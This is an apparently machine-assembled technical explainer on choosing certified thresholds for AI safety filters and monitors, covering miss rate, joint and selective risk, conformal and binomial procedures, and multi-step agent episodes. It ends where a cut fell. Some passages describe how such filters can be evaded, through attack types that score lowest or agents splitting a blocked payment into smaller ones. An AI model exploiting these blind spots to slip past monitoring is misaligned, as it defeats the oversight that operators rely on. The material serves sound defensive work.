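# Certifying safety filters with labelled data when detector scores are weak

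## What a safety filter's threshold decides and which risk it controls

A safety filter blocks some cases and allows the rest. A case can be a message to a chatbot, a payment proposed by a software agent, the next movement of a robot arm or an order for synthetic DNA. A detector first gives each case a number, the detector score, which is higher when the case is more likely to be unsafe. The filter blocks the case if the score reaches a threshold and allows it otherwise. Once the detector is fixed, the operator can adjust only the threshold, from low enough to block nearly every case to high enough to block almost none.

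Detectors are often only modestly better than chance at telling unsafe cases from safe ones. Label-based risk control is a family of statistical methods that can still choose a threshold with a guarantee. The operator collects cases that somebody has judged safe or unsafe, chooses a risk to control, and sets its largest acceptable value (the risk level, written α). A procedure then returns a threshold with a proof that the risk is at most α. The proof holds even when the detector's scores are weak. The operator's choice of risk matters because the usual candidates can differ tenfold for the same filter.

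### Where the scores and the labels come from

One common detector is a language model judge, which rates each case. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) had 23 such judges score the same 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a test suite for agents that use tools. Of these instructions, 97 were ordinary user tasks and 35 were the goals of planted attacks. Applying a threshold to a judge's ratings turns them into a filter.

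Other scores come from inside a model. A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's internal activations, and *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) examines probes as alarms on language-model agents. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) built something similar in *CORA* for an agent that operates a phone. A trained component converts the hidden state of a vision-language model into a risk between 0 and 1 for each tap, swipe or text entry the agent proposes. The phone carries out the action if the risk is at or below the threshold. Otherwise, a second model recommends asking the user, thinking again or giving up.

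Token probabilities take even less computation. A language model assigns a probability to each word fragment it writes, and a run of low probabilities suggests that something has gone wrong. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) fits a score to five summary statistics of these probabilities and compares it with a linear probe at predicting whether a model's worked answer to a maths problem is correct. The paper's scores rise with the chance of a correct answer, so they must be reversed to fit the convention used here, with a wrong answer as the "unsafe" case.

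The labelled outcome is a judgement of whether a case was actually unsafe. Balaji could determine this mechanically by comparing the final answer with the reference answer. Harm is harder to label. Feng and colleagues had each proposed action judged only on what was visible at that step. For large-scale testing, they used a language model to assign the labels, after checking it against human annotators on part of the data. The guarantee assumes the labels are correct, so it doesn't account for any kind of harm the labellers overlook.

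### Five rates from one filter

Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases are unsafe. The filter blocks 90 of the unsafe cases and 450 of the 900 safe ones. It therefore allows 460 cases, 10 of them unsafe.

| Rate | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | share of unsafe cases that the filter allows | 10/100 = 10% |
| False-block rate | share of safe cases that the filter blocks | 450/900 = 50% |
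| Joint risk | share of all cases that are both unsafe and allowed | 10/1,000 = 1% |
| Selective risk | share of allowed cases that are unsafe | 10/460 = 2.2% |
| Coverage | share of all cases that the filter allows | 460/1,000 = 46% |

Miss rate, joint risk and selective risk all count the same 10 cases. Only the denominator changes. With the prevalence, the share of unsafe cases among all cases (here 10%), two identities connect them:

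joint risk = prevalence × miss rate = 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

selective risk = joint risk ÷ coverage = 0.01 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 0.022

Coverage is never above 1, so selective risk is never below joint risk.

Work on guardrails for language models mostly reports the miss rate. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) sets limits of 10, 20 and 30 per cent on the share of attacks that a judge lets through. *LatentRiskBench* (2026), a benchmark for business agents, reports the miss rate as residual risk, which is the fraction of risky action sequences that still end in a policy violation after the guardrail has acted. The benchmark's false-block rate is broader than the one in the table because it counts unnecessary rewrites and referrals to a human as well as outright blocks.

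*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) traces selective risk to Chow's 1970 work on the trade-off between making errors and declining to decide, and to later research on classifiers that may abstain. The natural concern with such a classifier is how often it errs when it does answer, which corresponds directly to how often a filter errs on the cases it allows.

Bai and Jin (2026) give the clearest treatment of joint risk, which they call marginal deployment risk, in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*. Holding this risk at α means that the expected number of unsafe cases allowed, out of m cases in total, is at most αm. They recommend it when total harm across the whole stream of cases must stay within a fixed limit. When every allowed case should be low-risk, they recommend a selective measure, which is an average over the allowed cases in a batch. For large batches,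 this measure is close to the selective risk in the table.

It is easy to prove a bound on one of these risks and describe it as a bound on the other. Feng and colleagues use a loss that equals 1 when an action is harmful and the filter allows it, and they average it over all proposed actions, so they calibrate on joint risk. They then say that a level of 0.01 ensures that on average "no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful", which reads as a claim about the actions the phone carries out, and so about selective risk. In the 1,000-case example, joint risk is 1 per cent but that claim is false, because 2.2 per cent of the allowed cases are unsafe. The gap widens as the filter blocks more safe cases. If it allowed only 50 cases, 10 of them unsafe, joint risk would still be 1 per cent, but 20 per cent of the allowed cases would be unsafe.

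The rates also respond differently when the threshold moves. Raising it lets more cases through, so the miss rate and the joint risk can only rise or stay the same, but selective risk can also fall. For example, if a slightly higher threshold allows another 100 safe cases and no unsafe ones, selective risk drops from 10/460 (2.2 per cent) to 10/560 (1.8 per cent). Balaji points out that conformal risk control, a standard method, does not directly apply to selective risk for this reason. The operator also has to estimate the denominator, the share of cases allowed, from the same limited data. In *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, Yu and Liu (2026) treat selective risk as a ratio, with a separate confidence bound on the share allowed.

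The risk also depends on whether one case is a single action or a sequence of actions. When an agent takes several unsafe actions in a row, the chance that the filter misses at least one is higher than its miss rate per action. Ray gives the formula for the simplest situation, where all H steps are unsafe and the filter's errors are independent: the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − miss rate)^H. With a 10 per cent miss rate per action, that chance is 41 per cent over five steps.

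### Guarantees that allowing everything would meet

If the filter in the example allowed all 1,000 cases, its joint risk would be 100/1,000, which equals the prevalence. An operator can therefore guarantee a joint risk of at most 10 per cent without a filter, so the guarantee is no evidence that the filter works. This is a practical problem when harms are rare. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a limit of 1 per cent on payments that are both fraudulent and allowed is met even with the detector switched off. Feng and colleagues report a harm rate of 3.58 per cent for their phone agent with no filter, on the half of their benchmark that consists of harmful tasks. If that is a share of all proposed actions, the agent would meet a joint-risk limit of 5 per cent on those tasks without a filter.

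The same boundary applies to selective risk, because selective risk equals the prevalence at full coverage. Balaji calls a target non-vacuous only if it is strictly below the base error rate, and warns that even such a target can be loose. One of his models solved just 33 per cent of its problems, so a target of three quarters of its error rate would allow half of the accepted answers to be wrong. Still, to meet a target α below the prevalence, even a perfect detector, which blocks only unsafe cases, must block at least (prevalence − α)/(1 − α) of all cases. In the example, a target of 2 per cent means blocking at least 82 of the 1,000.

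A filter that allows everything has a miss rate of 100 per cent however rare unsafe cases are, so any limit below that rules it out. This is a good reason to prefer the miss rate when the prevalence is low or unknown. The drawback is that the miss rate alone does not show how much harm gets through. A filter that misses 10 of 100 unsafe cases has the same miss rate as one that misses 10,000 of 100,000.

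The filter at the opposite end, block-all, allows nothing. Its miss rate and joint risk are zero. Its selective risk is zero divided by zero, which is set to zero by convention. Block-all therefore meets every risk level, and the procedures use it when they cannot certify any other threshold.

### The ROC curve, and what the AUC leaves open

Each threshold gives one miss rate and one false-block rate. The ROC curve plots the detection rate (one minus the miss rate) against the false-block rate as the threshold varies. The example filter, which detects 90 per cent of unsafe cases and blocks 50 per cent of safe ones, is one point on this curve. A random score would have to block 90 per cent of safe cases to detect as many unsafe ones.

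For a one-off decision, Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma to show that each miss rate has a lowest attainable false-block rate given the information available. No other rule or combination of rules using the same information can achieve a lower one, so better thresholding cannot make up for a weak score. Plain thresholds reach that limit if the score ranks cases by how strongly the evidence points to a violation.

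The AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. Ray's 23 judges ranged from 0.660 to 0.858. The AUC is convenient for comparing detectors, but an operator works at one point on the curve, which the AUC does not determine. The example's point, 90 per cent detection at 50 per cent false blocks, is consistent with any AUC from 0.70 to 0.90, assuming the curve never gets steeper from left to right. Ray therefore asks for a target that limits both rates, such as a miss rate of at most 5 per cent with a false-block rate of at most 10 per cent.

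*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), a study of filters on language models' tool calls, reports very different rates of needless intervention for two scores with similar AUCs. A score with an AUC of 0.74 led to needless intervention in 77 per cent of cases, while one with an AUC of 0.76 did so in 38 per cent. However, the second score used information that a deployed detector would not have.

### Calibration cases and exchangeability

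The operator chooses the threshold using a calibration set of labelled cases that are kept out of the detector's training and used only for this choice. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, suggest a moderate number, for instance 500. Cases from the training data would make the detector look better than it is, because it was trained on their labels. If the operator picks the threshold at which the observed risk on the calibration set just reaches α, the risk on future traffic may still exceed α, because the calibration set can look safer by chance. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, call this the naive rule and stress that it never had a guarantee. The procedures with proofs leave a margin for chance.

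All of them assume some form of exchangeability. The calibration cases and the next deployed case are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally likely, which means the new case does not differ systematically from the old ones. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), which studies filters that vet a proposed action before it happens, gives a sufficient condition, which is that the calibration cases and the new case are drawn independently from one distribution and the score is final before anyone looks at the calibration cases.

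Even small choices in how data are collected can violate this assumption. Several answers to one maths problem resemble each other, so Balaji uses only one answer per problem in each run. Feng and colleagues keep each task and episode entirely within the training, calibration or test data. Zhou and Wang study a case that breaks the assumption outright, in which an acoustic detector is calibrated on some types of machine and then installed on others.

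The chosen risk also determines how closely the calibration data must match deployment. Because the miss rate depends only on unsafe cases, Ray's version of the guarantee requires only that the unsafe calibration cases be exchangeable with the unsafe cases in deployment. Suppose the prevalence in the example doubles to 20 per cent, while the distribution of cases within the unsafe and safe groups stays the same. The miss rate stays at 10 per cent, but the joint risk doubles to 2 per cent and the selective risk rises from 2.2 to 4.8 per cent (20 of 420 allowed cases). A certificate for the joint or selective risk issued before the change may no longer hold.

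### Valid filters and useful ones

A filter is valid if its risk bound holds, and useful if it lets through a good share of the safe traffic. Angelopoulos and Bates make this distinction for prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers built to contain the right one with a chosen probability. They note that the guarantee holds for any score, even an uninformative one, but that the usefulness of the sets depends mainly on the score. Bai and Jin likewise note that the validity of their procedures does not depend on the choice of score.

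A filter with a useless detector can still have a low miss rate if it blocks enough cases. If the 1,000 cases are given random scores and the threshold is set to block 90 per cent of them, the filter blocks on average 90 unsafe cases and 810 safe ones. Its miss rate is 10 per cent and its joint risk is 1 per cent, the same as for the original filter, so a certificate on either risk would look identical. But only 90 safe cases get through, compared with 450 under the original filter.

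Selective risk, the share of allowed cases that are unsafe, stays the same when a filter blocks more cases at random. Of the 100 cases that the random filter allows, 10 are unsafe, so its selective risk is 10 per cent, equal to the prevalence. An operator with a useless score can therefore reach any target miss rate or joint risk by blocking more cases, but cannot bring selective risk below the prevalence without blocking everything.

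Most certificates bound the risk without guaranteeing coverage, the share of cases the filter allows. The sources that *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* reviews either maximise coverage or report it, but do not guarantee it together with selective risk. Yu and Liu's certificate includes a minimum coverage, and a filter that blocks everything cannot meet any minimum above zero.

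## Proofs that a labelled threshold meets its risk level with any score

A filter with random scores can meet any limit on the miss rate by blocking enough cases, but the operator still has to find out how many are enough. Four procedures use labelled data to determine this. Each one counts the unsafe cases that a candidate threshold would have allowed, adds a margin for sampling error and compares the result with the risk level α. They differ in the size of the margin, the guarantee they provide and the risks they can handle.

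The same example works for most of these proofs. An operator has 199 labelled unsafe cases, each with a different detector score, and wants a miss rate of at most 5 per cent.

### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give the simplest rule. Every case has a loss at every threshold, and no loss exceeds some maximum B. For the miss rate, the loss of an unsafe case is 1 if the filter allows it and 0 if the filter blocks it, so B = 1. Raising the threshold can turn a 0 into a 1 but never a 1 into a 0. A loss that moves in only one direction like this is monotone. The rule takes the highest threshold t at which

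(L₁(t) + … + Lₙ(t) + B) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α,

where Lᵢ(t) is the loss of calibration case i. The extra B stands in for the next case, whose loss the operator cannot know yet and so takes to be as bad as possible. If no threshold satisfies the inequality, the rule returns block-all, which happens whenever there are too few labels for the chosen α.

With 199 unsafe cases and α = 0.05, the rule allows at most nine misses, because (9 + 1)/200 = 0.05, while (10 + 1)/200 = 0.055 exceeds α. The operator sorts the 199 scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the tenth score, so that nine cases fall below it.

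The guarantee is that the expected loss on the next case is at most α. To prove this for the miss rate, we rank the score of a new unsafe case together with the 199 others. The filter misses the new case exactly when the new case's score is below the tenth-lowest of the other 199, that is, when it ranks among the ten lowest of all 200. If the cases are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to hold each of the 200 ranks, so the chance of a miss is 10/200, or 5 per cent.

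A second argument covers graded losses, such as the money lost to a fraudulent payment, up to some cap. Suppose the operator could also see the new case's loss and chose t′, the highest threshold at which all n + 1 losses average at most α. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at t′ is at most α. The actual rule assigns the new case the largest possible loss, so its threshold is no higher than t′. Since the loss never falls as the threshold rises, the expected loss at the actual threshold is also at most α.

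The proof holds even if unsafe cases score no higher than safe ones, because its ranking step compares the new unsafe case only with other unsafe cases. Random numbers put those cases in a random order just as well as a good detector does. Safe cases do not enter the calculation, but the filter blocks more of them when the score is weak. If the scores are random numbers between 0 and 1, the tenth-lowest of 199 unsafe scores is 0.05 on average, so the filter blocks about 95 per cent of safe cases.

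The same rule can control joint risk if the calibration set includes all labelled cases and the loss is 1 for each case that is both unsafe and allowed. The same limit then gives a much weaker guarantee. If 10 per cent of 199 calibration cases are unsafe, there are about 20 unsafe cases, and the rule still permits nine misses, almost half of them.

The margin is close to the smallest possible. Under mild conditions, including independent cases and continuous scores, the expected miss rate is at least α − 1/(n + 1), or 4.5 per cent in the example. For graded losses the lower bound is α − 2B/(n + 1), which Angelopoulos and colleagues show cannot be improved in general. They also tested the rule on images of gut polyps, with the share of polyp pixels missed as the loss and a target of 10 per cent. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 1,000 calibration images, the loss averaged 9.87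 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points between splits.

### A guarantee for most calibration sets

That variation is the main weakness of a guarantee in expectation. The 5 per cent in the example is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected, but the operator collects only one. For continuous scores, the true miss rate of a filter whose threshold is the tenth-lowest of 199 scores follows a beta distribution with parameters 10 and 190. Its mean is 5 per cent, but the miss rate is above 5 per cent for 46 per cent of calibration sets and above 7 per cent for about one set in ten.

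In *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) give a procedure that keeps the true risk at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ. The operator chooses the failure probability δ, for which the paper suggests 10 per cent as a typical value. At each threshold, the operator calculates an upper confidence bound, which falls below the true risk at that threshold with probability at most δ. The procedure then takes the highest threshold for which the bound is below α at that threshold and at every lower one.

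For the miss rate, the binomial distribution gives this bound exactly. A threshold passes if a filter with a true miss rate of 5 per cent would have less than a δ chance of producing as few misses as were observed, or fewer. Such a filter has a 6.4 per cent chance of missing five or fewer of 199 unsafe cases, and a 12.7 per cent chance of missing six or fewer. At δ = 10 per cent, the operator can therefore accept five misses, compared with nine under conformal risk control, and sets the threshold at the sixth-lowest score.

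The operator can search through thousands of thresholds with a bound that is reliable only at one threshold at a time, because the guarantee needs the bound to hold at only one of them. This threshold, t\*, is the highest one whose true risk is at most α. It is unknown, but it does not depend on the calibration data, and if the risk is continuous, the true risk at t\* is exactly α. The procedure fails only if it picks a threshold above t\*. For that to happen, its upper bound at t\* must have been below α, and so below the true risk there, which happens with probability at most δ. Bates and colleagues point out that this works only because the risk is monotone. Otherwise the bound would have to hold at all thresholds at once.

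Whatever the score, the number of misses at t\* follows a binomial distribution with 199 trials and a 5 per cent chance of a miss in each. A better or worse detector changes t\* and therefore how many safe cases the filter blocks.

Giving up four misses lowers the average true miss rate from 5 to 3 per cent, and the rate exceeds 5 per cent for only 6.4 per cent of calibration sets instead of 46. It also lowers the threshold, so the filter allows fewer safe cases. With random scores, the share of safe cases allowed drops from 5 to 3 per cent on average, and a better detector also loses some safe traffic. An operator who recalibrates every week on fresh labels can reasonably settle for the average guarantee, because good and bad weeks offset each other. If the filter is certified once and then runs for years, its miss rate depends on a single calibration set, so the operator should want the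 stronger guarantee.

The choice of confidence bound also matters. The simplest bound, from Hoeffding's inequality, requires the observed risk to be below α − √(ln(1/δ)/2n). With 199 cases and δ = 10 per cent, the square root is 0.076, which is larger than α, so even a threshold with no misses fails, leaving the operator with block-all. Bates and colleagues present the Hoeffding bound only as an illustration. Their Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which is valid for any loss between 0 and 1, allows four misses in the example. For losses that are either 0 or 1, they recommend always using the exact binomial bound.

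### Testing thresholds one at a time

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) avoids the need for monotonicity by testing each threshold as a hypothesis. The operator lists candidate thresholds in advance. For each one, the null hypothesis is that its risk is above α, and the p-value bounds the chance that a filter with a risk of α or more would do at least as well on the calibration set. A small p-value is evidence that the threshold's risk is at most α. For the miss rate, the p-values are the binomial probabilities above.

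An operator who tests many bad thresholds will see some of them pass by luck. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing δ by the number of candidates N. Each bad threshold then passes with probability at most δ/N, and there are at most N of them, so the chance that any passes is at most δ. This makes the test much stricter. With 100 candidates and δ = 10 per cent, a threshold needs a p-value of 0.001 or less, instead of 0.1. It can therefore miss at most one of the 199 cases (p = 0.0004), since two misses give p = 0.0024.

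Fixed-sequence testing is less conservative. The operator chooses an order before looking at the calibration data, for example from the lowest threshold upwards, then tests each candidate at the full δ and stops at the first failure. To certify any bad threshold, the procedure must first certify the earliest bad one in that order, and the chance of that is at most δ. For the miss rate, with closely spaced candidates, the operator is back to five misses. Any order chosen in advance gives a valid guarantee, but a poor order may stop the procedure before it reaches a useful threshold.

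With probability at least 1 − δ, all the thresholds that pass meet the risk level simultaneously. The operator can therefore choose any of them, even by comparing their false-block rates on the same calibration data.

| Rule for the miss rate (199 unsafe cases, α = 5%, δ = 10% where it applies) | Misses tolerated | Average true miss rate | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
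| Conformal risk control | 9 | 5% | 46% |
| Exact binomial bound, or fixed-sequence tests on a fine grid | 5 | 3% | 6.4% |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus bound | 4 | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Binomial tests, Bonferroni with 100 candidates | 1 | at most 1% | at most 0.04% |
| Simple Hoeffding bound | none (block-all) | 0% | 0% |

The last two columns assume continuous scores. In the Bonferroni row, the operator asked for a failure probability of at most 10 per cent, but the correction set a much lower threshold than needed, which reduced the probability to below 0.1 per cent.

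### Selective risk

Controlling selective risk requires testing. The Clopper–Pearson selective threshold, which goes back to Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 work on classifiers that may abstain, uses the same binomial bound with a different denominator. Suppose that, at a threshold fixed in advance, the filter allows A of the calibration cases and U of these are unsafe. If the cases are independent draws from one distribution, then given A, U is binomial with a success probability equal to the selective risk. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit is the largest selective risk at which a count of U or lower has probability at least δ. The threshold passes if this limit is below α.

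For the earlier filter, with 10 unsafe cases among the 460 it allowed, the upper limit at δ = 10 per cent is about 3.3 per cent. The operator could certify this filter at α = 3.5 per cent but not at 3 per cent, provided they considered only this threshold. An operator who searches over thresholds needs to correct for the search, either by dividing δ among the thresholds or by fixing the order in which to test them.

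Searching over thresholds needed no correction for the miss rate because the true risk crosses α only once as the threshold rises. Selective risk can cross it several times. Suppose the 20 lowest-scoring cases include 2 unsafe ones, the next 80 include none and the next 100 include 6. A filter that allows the first 20 has a selective risk of 10 per cent. Allowing the first 100 lowers it to 2 per cent, and allowing all 200 raises it to 4 per cent. With α = 3 per cent, only the middle threshold is acceptable. A detector that fails to recognise some attacks produces this pattern, because those attacks get the lowest scores and a higher threshold dilutes them with safe cases. No single t\* then separates the acceptable thresholds from the unacceptable ones, so the proof for upper confidence bounds no longer applies.

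It also makes the order of testing harder to choose. In this example, a sequence that starts at the lowest threshold stops immediately. Low thresholds are hard to certify even without a blind spot, because the filter allows so few cases. If it allows 20 cases and none is unsafe, the p-value at α = 3 per cent is 0.97²⁰ = 0.54. *Learn then Test* offers a variant that starts the sequence at several points and divides δ among them.

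The binomial argument holds for every score here too. But if the score is useless and α is below the prevalence, all the null hypotheses are true, so the operator has nothing to certify and the procedure returns block-all with probability at least 1 − δ.

### What the 2026 work on non-monotone losses adds

The proof behind conformal risk control's smaller margin fails at its last step for selective risk, because a lower threshold no longer implies a lower loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed in *Conformal Risk Control* that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to its maximum, B. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) quantifies this with a version of the counterexample that has m bad thresholds and one that blocks everything. Each bad threshold has its own independent losses of 0 or 1, with a mean p above α. If each bad threshold passes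 by luck with probability q, the expected loss is p(1 − (1 − q)ᵐ).

With 199 cases, α = 5 per cent and p = 10 per cent, q is about 0.4 per cent. The expected loss is 3.1 per cent with 100 bad thresholds, which is within the limit, but 9.8 per cent with 1,000. The excess loss comes from searching too many thresholds with too few labels. Real filters should do better because neighbouring thresholds make the same decision on almost every case, so their errors are far from independent.

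The original remedy was to replace each loss with the worst value it takes at that threshold or any lower one, which makes it monotone. This does not help with selective risk. The standard way to write selective risk as an average loss, also used in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026), assigns a loss of 1 to an unsafe case that the filter allows, 0 to a safe case that it allows, and α to any case that it blocks. The average loss is at most α exactly when the share of unsafe cases among the allowed ones is at most α. But because a blocked safe case has a loss of α, the replacement gives every safe case a loss of at least α at every threshold. The average therefore can never fall below α, and adding the margin for the next case pushes the total above α, so the rule always returns block-all.

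Angelopoulos looks instead at how much the chosen threshold depends on any single case. The proof leaves out each of the n + 1 cases in turn, chooses a threshold from the rest and records the loss on the case left out. It then compares the average of these losses with that of a reference rule that uses all n + 1 cases. If the difference is at most β and the reference rule has an expected loss of at most α − β, the expected loss in deployment is at most α. This follows from exchangeability, because a deployed case is the one that calibration left out. For monotone losses β is zero, and the result reduces to ordinary conformal risk control.

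For selective risk, Angelopoulos shows that β is at most 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K]/(n + 1), where K is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the score ranking when one case is removed. With 999 calibration cases, α = 5 per cent and an average K of 3, the excess in the average charge is at most 0.6 percentage points. Dividing by coverage gives the excess in selective risk, but the paper's corollary on selective accuracy omits this step. For a filter that allows 46 per cent of cases, the excess in selective risk is at most 1.2 points.

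Of the guarantees here, only this one has a margin that depends on the quality of the score. Angelopoulos bounds the average of K by the expected number of places in the ranking where the running error rate lies in a narrow band just above α. He expects K to be small for models that rank cases reasonably well. When the error rate passes cleanly through α, the number of such places stays roughly constant as n grows, and the excess shrinks like 1/n. If the score is useless and every case has probability α of being unsafe, the bound on K grows like √n, so the guaranteed excess shrinks only like 1/√n. He also suggests estimating the average of K by resampling the calibration data, which is practical, but a certificate that relies on that estimate is no longer fully proven.

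Aldirawi and colleagues need no such quantity. For m candidate thresholds and losses between 0 and 1, they prove that conformal risk control exceeds α by at most

√(ln(2m)/2n) + 1/(2√(2n ln(2m))).

With 100 candidates, the excess is at most 5.6 percentage points for 1,000 calibration cases, 1.8 points for 10,000 and 0.6 points for 100,000. They also construct cases in which this rule exceeds α by an amount of order √(ln m/n), so a better proof for the same rule would not lower the bound much. The operator can keep the risk at α by subtracting the bound on the excess from α before calibrating, but this is impossible at α = 5 per cent with only 1,000 cases, because the bound is larger than α.

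Selective risk adds a difficulty because the corrected theorem requires the lowest threshold to have an expected loss below the reduced level. The threshold that blocks everything has a selective loss of exactly α, so it does not qualify, and the operator would have to know another safe threshold beforehand. With a few hundred or a few thousand labels, testing thresholds with the exact binomial bound looks like the better choice for selective risk.

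### Filters that act many times

For agents that take many actions in one task, Ray proves two guarantees that cover a whole episode of up to H steps. In the first, the operator calibrates the miss rate per action to α/H. Given the threshold, the chance that an episode goes wrong is at most the sum of each step's chance of being unsafe multiplied by the miss rate. Each step's chance of being unsafe is at most 1, so this sum is at most H times the miss rate. The expected miss rate is at most α/H, so the expected value of the sum is at most α.

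Because the per-episode limit is divided by H, longer episodes need more labels. With 199 labelled unsafe actions and a limit of 5 per cent per episode, an episode of five steps needs a miss rate of 1 per cent per action. Conformal risk control then allows one miss among the labelled actions, compared with nine for a single-step episode. At ten steps it allows none, and from eleven steps on it returns block-all.

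Adding up the chances of a miss overstates the risk only slightly. If all five actions are unsafe and the errors are independent, a 1 per cent miss rate per action gives 4.9 per cent per episode, compared with a sum of 5 per cent. Most of the slack comes from assuming that every action is unsafe. The sum in the proof is the expected number of unsafe proposals per episode times the miss rate. An operator who knew that an agent makes at most 0.5 unsafe proposals per episode on average could calibrate to a miss rate of 10 per cent instead of 1. But that average must stay at or below 0.5 in deployment, and an attacker can raise it.

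The second guarantee treats each episode as one calibration case. The loss is 1 if the filter would allow at least one unsafe action in the episode, that is, if the lowest score among the episode's unsafe actions falls below the threshold. This loss is monotone, so the ordinary rule applies with no factor of H. With 199 labelled episodes, up to nine may contain a missed unsafe action, regardless of episode length.

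However, whole episodes must be exchangeable with those in deployment, which Ray notes is a stronger requirement than exchangeability of single actions. Someone must also label every action in 199 episodes. The limit now applies to all episodes, so a filter that allows everything can meet it when unsafe proposals are rare, as with joint risk. Calibrating only on episodes that contain an unsafe action avoids this problem.

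Both guarantees are less reliable when blocking changes what the agent does next. For example, an agent may split a blocked payment into smaller ones. Ray describes two systems that behave identically as long as the filter allows the first action. When the filter blocks that action, one system stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. Logs recorded without a filter are the same for both systems, so the operator cannot use them to determine which one is running. Calibration episodes for a certificate should therefore come from runs with a filter in place, but even then a different threshold may produce different episodes.

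### Several filters in sequence

Many systems run more than one detector. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) considers a chain of scores for a language model's response, each with its own threshold and consequence. The first score above its threshold determines which consequence applies. In one of the paper's examples, a high unsafety score makes the system decline to answer. If the response passes that check but is too similar to earlier ones, the system generates another. Each consequence has a drawback, such as inconvenience to the user.

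The method keeps the expected cost of each filter's interventions within a budget the operator sets. This guarantee differs from a limit on the miss rate. If every refusal costs 1 and the budget is 0.05, the first filter may refuse at most 5 per cent of all cases, safe or unsafe. When the costs are constant and the scores do not depend on a correct answer, calibration does not need labelled outcomes. Within the budgets, the method tries to minimise the expected cost of the responses that get through, which could include harm. The theory shows that the method comes close to the minimum, but the method does not keep that cost below a level the operator chooses.

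The mathematics is difficult because the thresholds interact. Raising the first threshold sends more cases to the second filter, which then intervenes more often. An operator ignores the error in the first threshold if they set it from the data and then set the second as though the first had been fixed in advance. Joshi and colleagues show that their own baseline method, which does this with no margin, can exceed its budgets by any amount.

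MultiRisk sets the first threshold by conformal risk control. It then recalculates that threshold with a slightly smaller budget, reduced by an amount of order 1/(n + 1), and uses the resulting, somewhat higher value only as a stand-in when it sets the second threshold. The proof places another threshold between the actual one and the stand-in. This threshold depends symmetrically on all n + 1 cases, so the exchangeability argument applies to it. The second filter receives at least as many cases under the stand-in as in the real system, so a budget that holds for the stand-in also holds for the real system. With more filters, the method repeats this step.

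Each filter also uses nearly all of its budget if the scores are continuous, the costs are positive and some further conditions hold. The unused part is of order 1/n, where n is the number of cases, but the constant grows quickly from one filter to the next. In the paper's example with three filters and costs between 0.5 and 1, the third filter can leave as much as 17.5/(n + 1) unused, which is 8.75 percentage points with 199 cases and 0.35 points with 5,000.

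An operator who wants to limit the miss rate of a chain can more simply control all the thresholds with one parameter, so that they rise and fall together. The chain misses an unsafe case if every score is below its threshold, so raising the thresholds can only add misses. The loss is monotone again, and the operator can use the rule for a single filter, which allows nine misses in 199. *Learn then Test* can handle thresholds that move separately, but there are then many more combinations to test.

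How much a second detector helps depends on whether the two fail on the same cases. Ray gives the limits for a system that blocks whenever any detector raises an alarm. If two detectors each miss 10 per cent of unsafe cases and each block 20 per cent of safe ones, the pair misses between 0 and 10 per cent of unsafe cases and blocks between 20 and 40 per cent of safe ones. Multiplying the two miss rates to get 1 per cent assumes that the errors are independent. Calibrating the pair as a single system avoids that assumption.

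### What the proofs assume

The score must be final before calibration starts, including the detector's weights, the prompt of a language model judge and any rule for combining scores. Bates and colleagues note that the training data can come from anywhere, as long as the calibration and deployment cases come from the same distribution. The operator cannot try several detectors on the calibration set, keep the one that looks best and report its certificate as though it had been the only candidate. Someone choosing among 23 detectors, the number that Ray compared, could run a fixed-sequence test for each at a failure probability of δ/23. In the 199-case example, this reduces the number of tolerated misses from five to two. Choosing the detector on separate data instead keeps the number at five.

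The labels must also be correct. Suppose labellers mark 10 per cent of unsafe cases as safe. These cases never enter the calibration set for the miss rate, so a certificate at 5 per cent applies only to the other 90 per cent. If the filter allows all the mislabelled cases, which is plausible when whatever makes them hard for labellers to recognise also gives them low detector scores, the true miss rate is 0.9 × 5 + 10 = 14.5 per cent. Mistakes in the other direction usually reduce coverage instead. Labelling ten safe cases with very low scores as unsafe would be enough to move the threshold in the example to the bottom of the range, where the filter blocks nearly everything.

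Conformal risk control and the episode guarantees require exchangeability. The binomial bounds and tests require independent draws from one distribution, which is a slightly stronger condition. Real deployments often break both conditions. Even when they hold, the guarantee is an average over the mix of unsafe cases in the calibration set. If one type of attack makes up 4 per cent of the unsafe cases and always gets the lowest scores, a filter can miss every instance of it and still have a miss rate below 5 per cent. An operator worried about a particular type has to collect enough labelled examples of it and calibrate on those separately.

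## Calculations of what a weaker score costs

At a miss rate of 5 per cent, a filter with random scores blocks 95 per cent of safe cases and a filter with a perfect detector blocks none, yet both can hold the same certificate. To get the guarantee, an operator must accept the false-block rate at the chosen miss rate, which can be read from the detector's ROC curve. The calculations below ignore sampling error by setting the threshold to give exactly the chosen miss rate. A certified threshold is usually lower and blocks somewhat more safe cases.

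### The cheapest way to catch unsafe cases

Suppose a detector rates every case from 1 to 4, and the operator knows how many of 100 unsafe and 100 safe cases received each rating.

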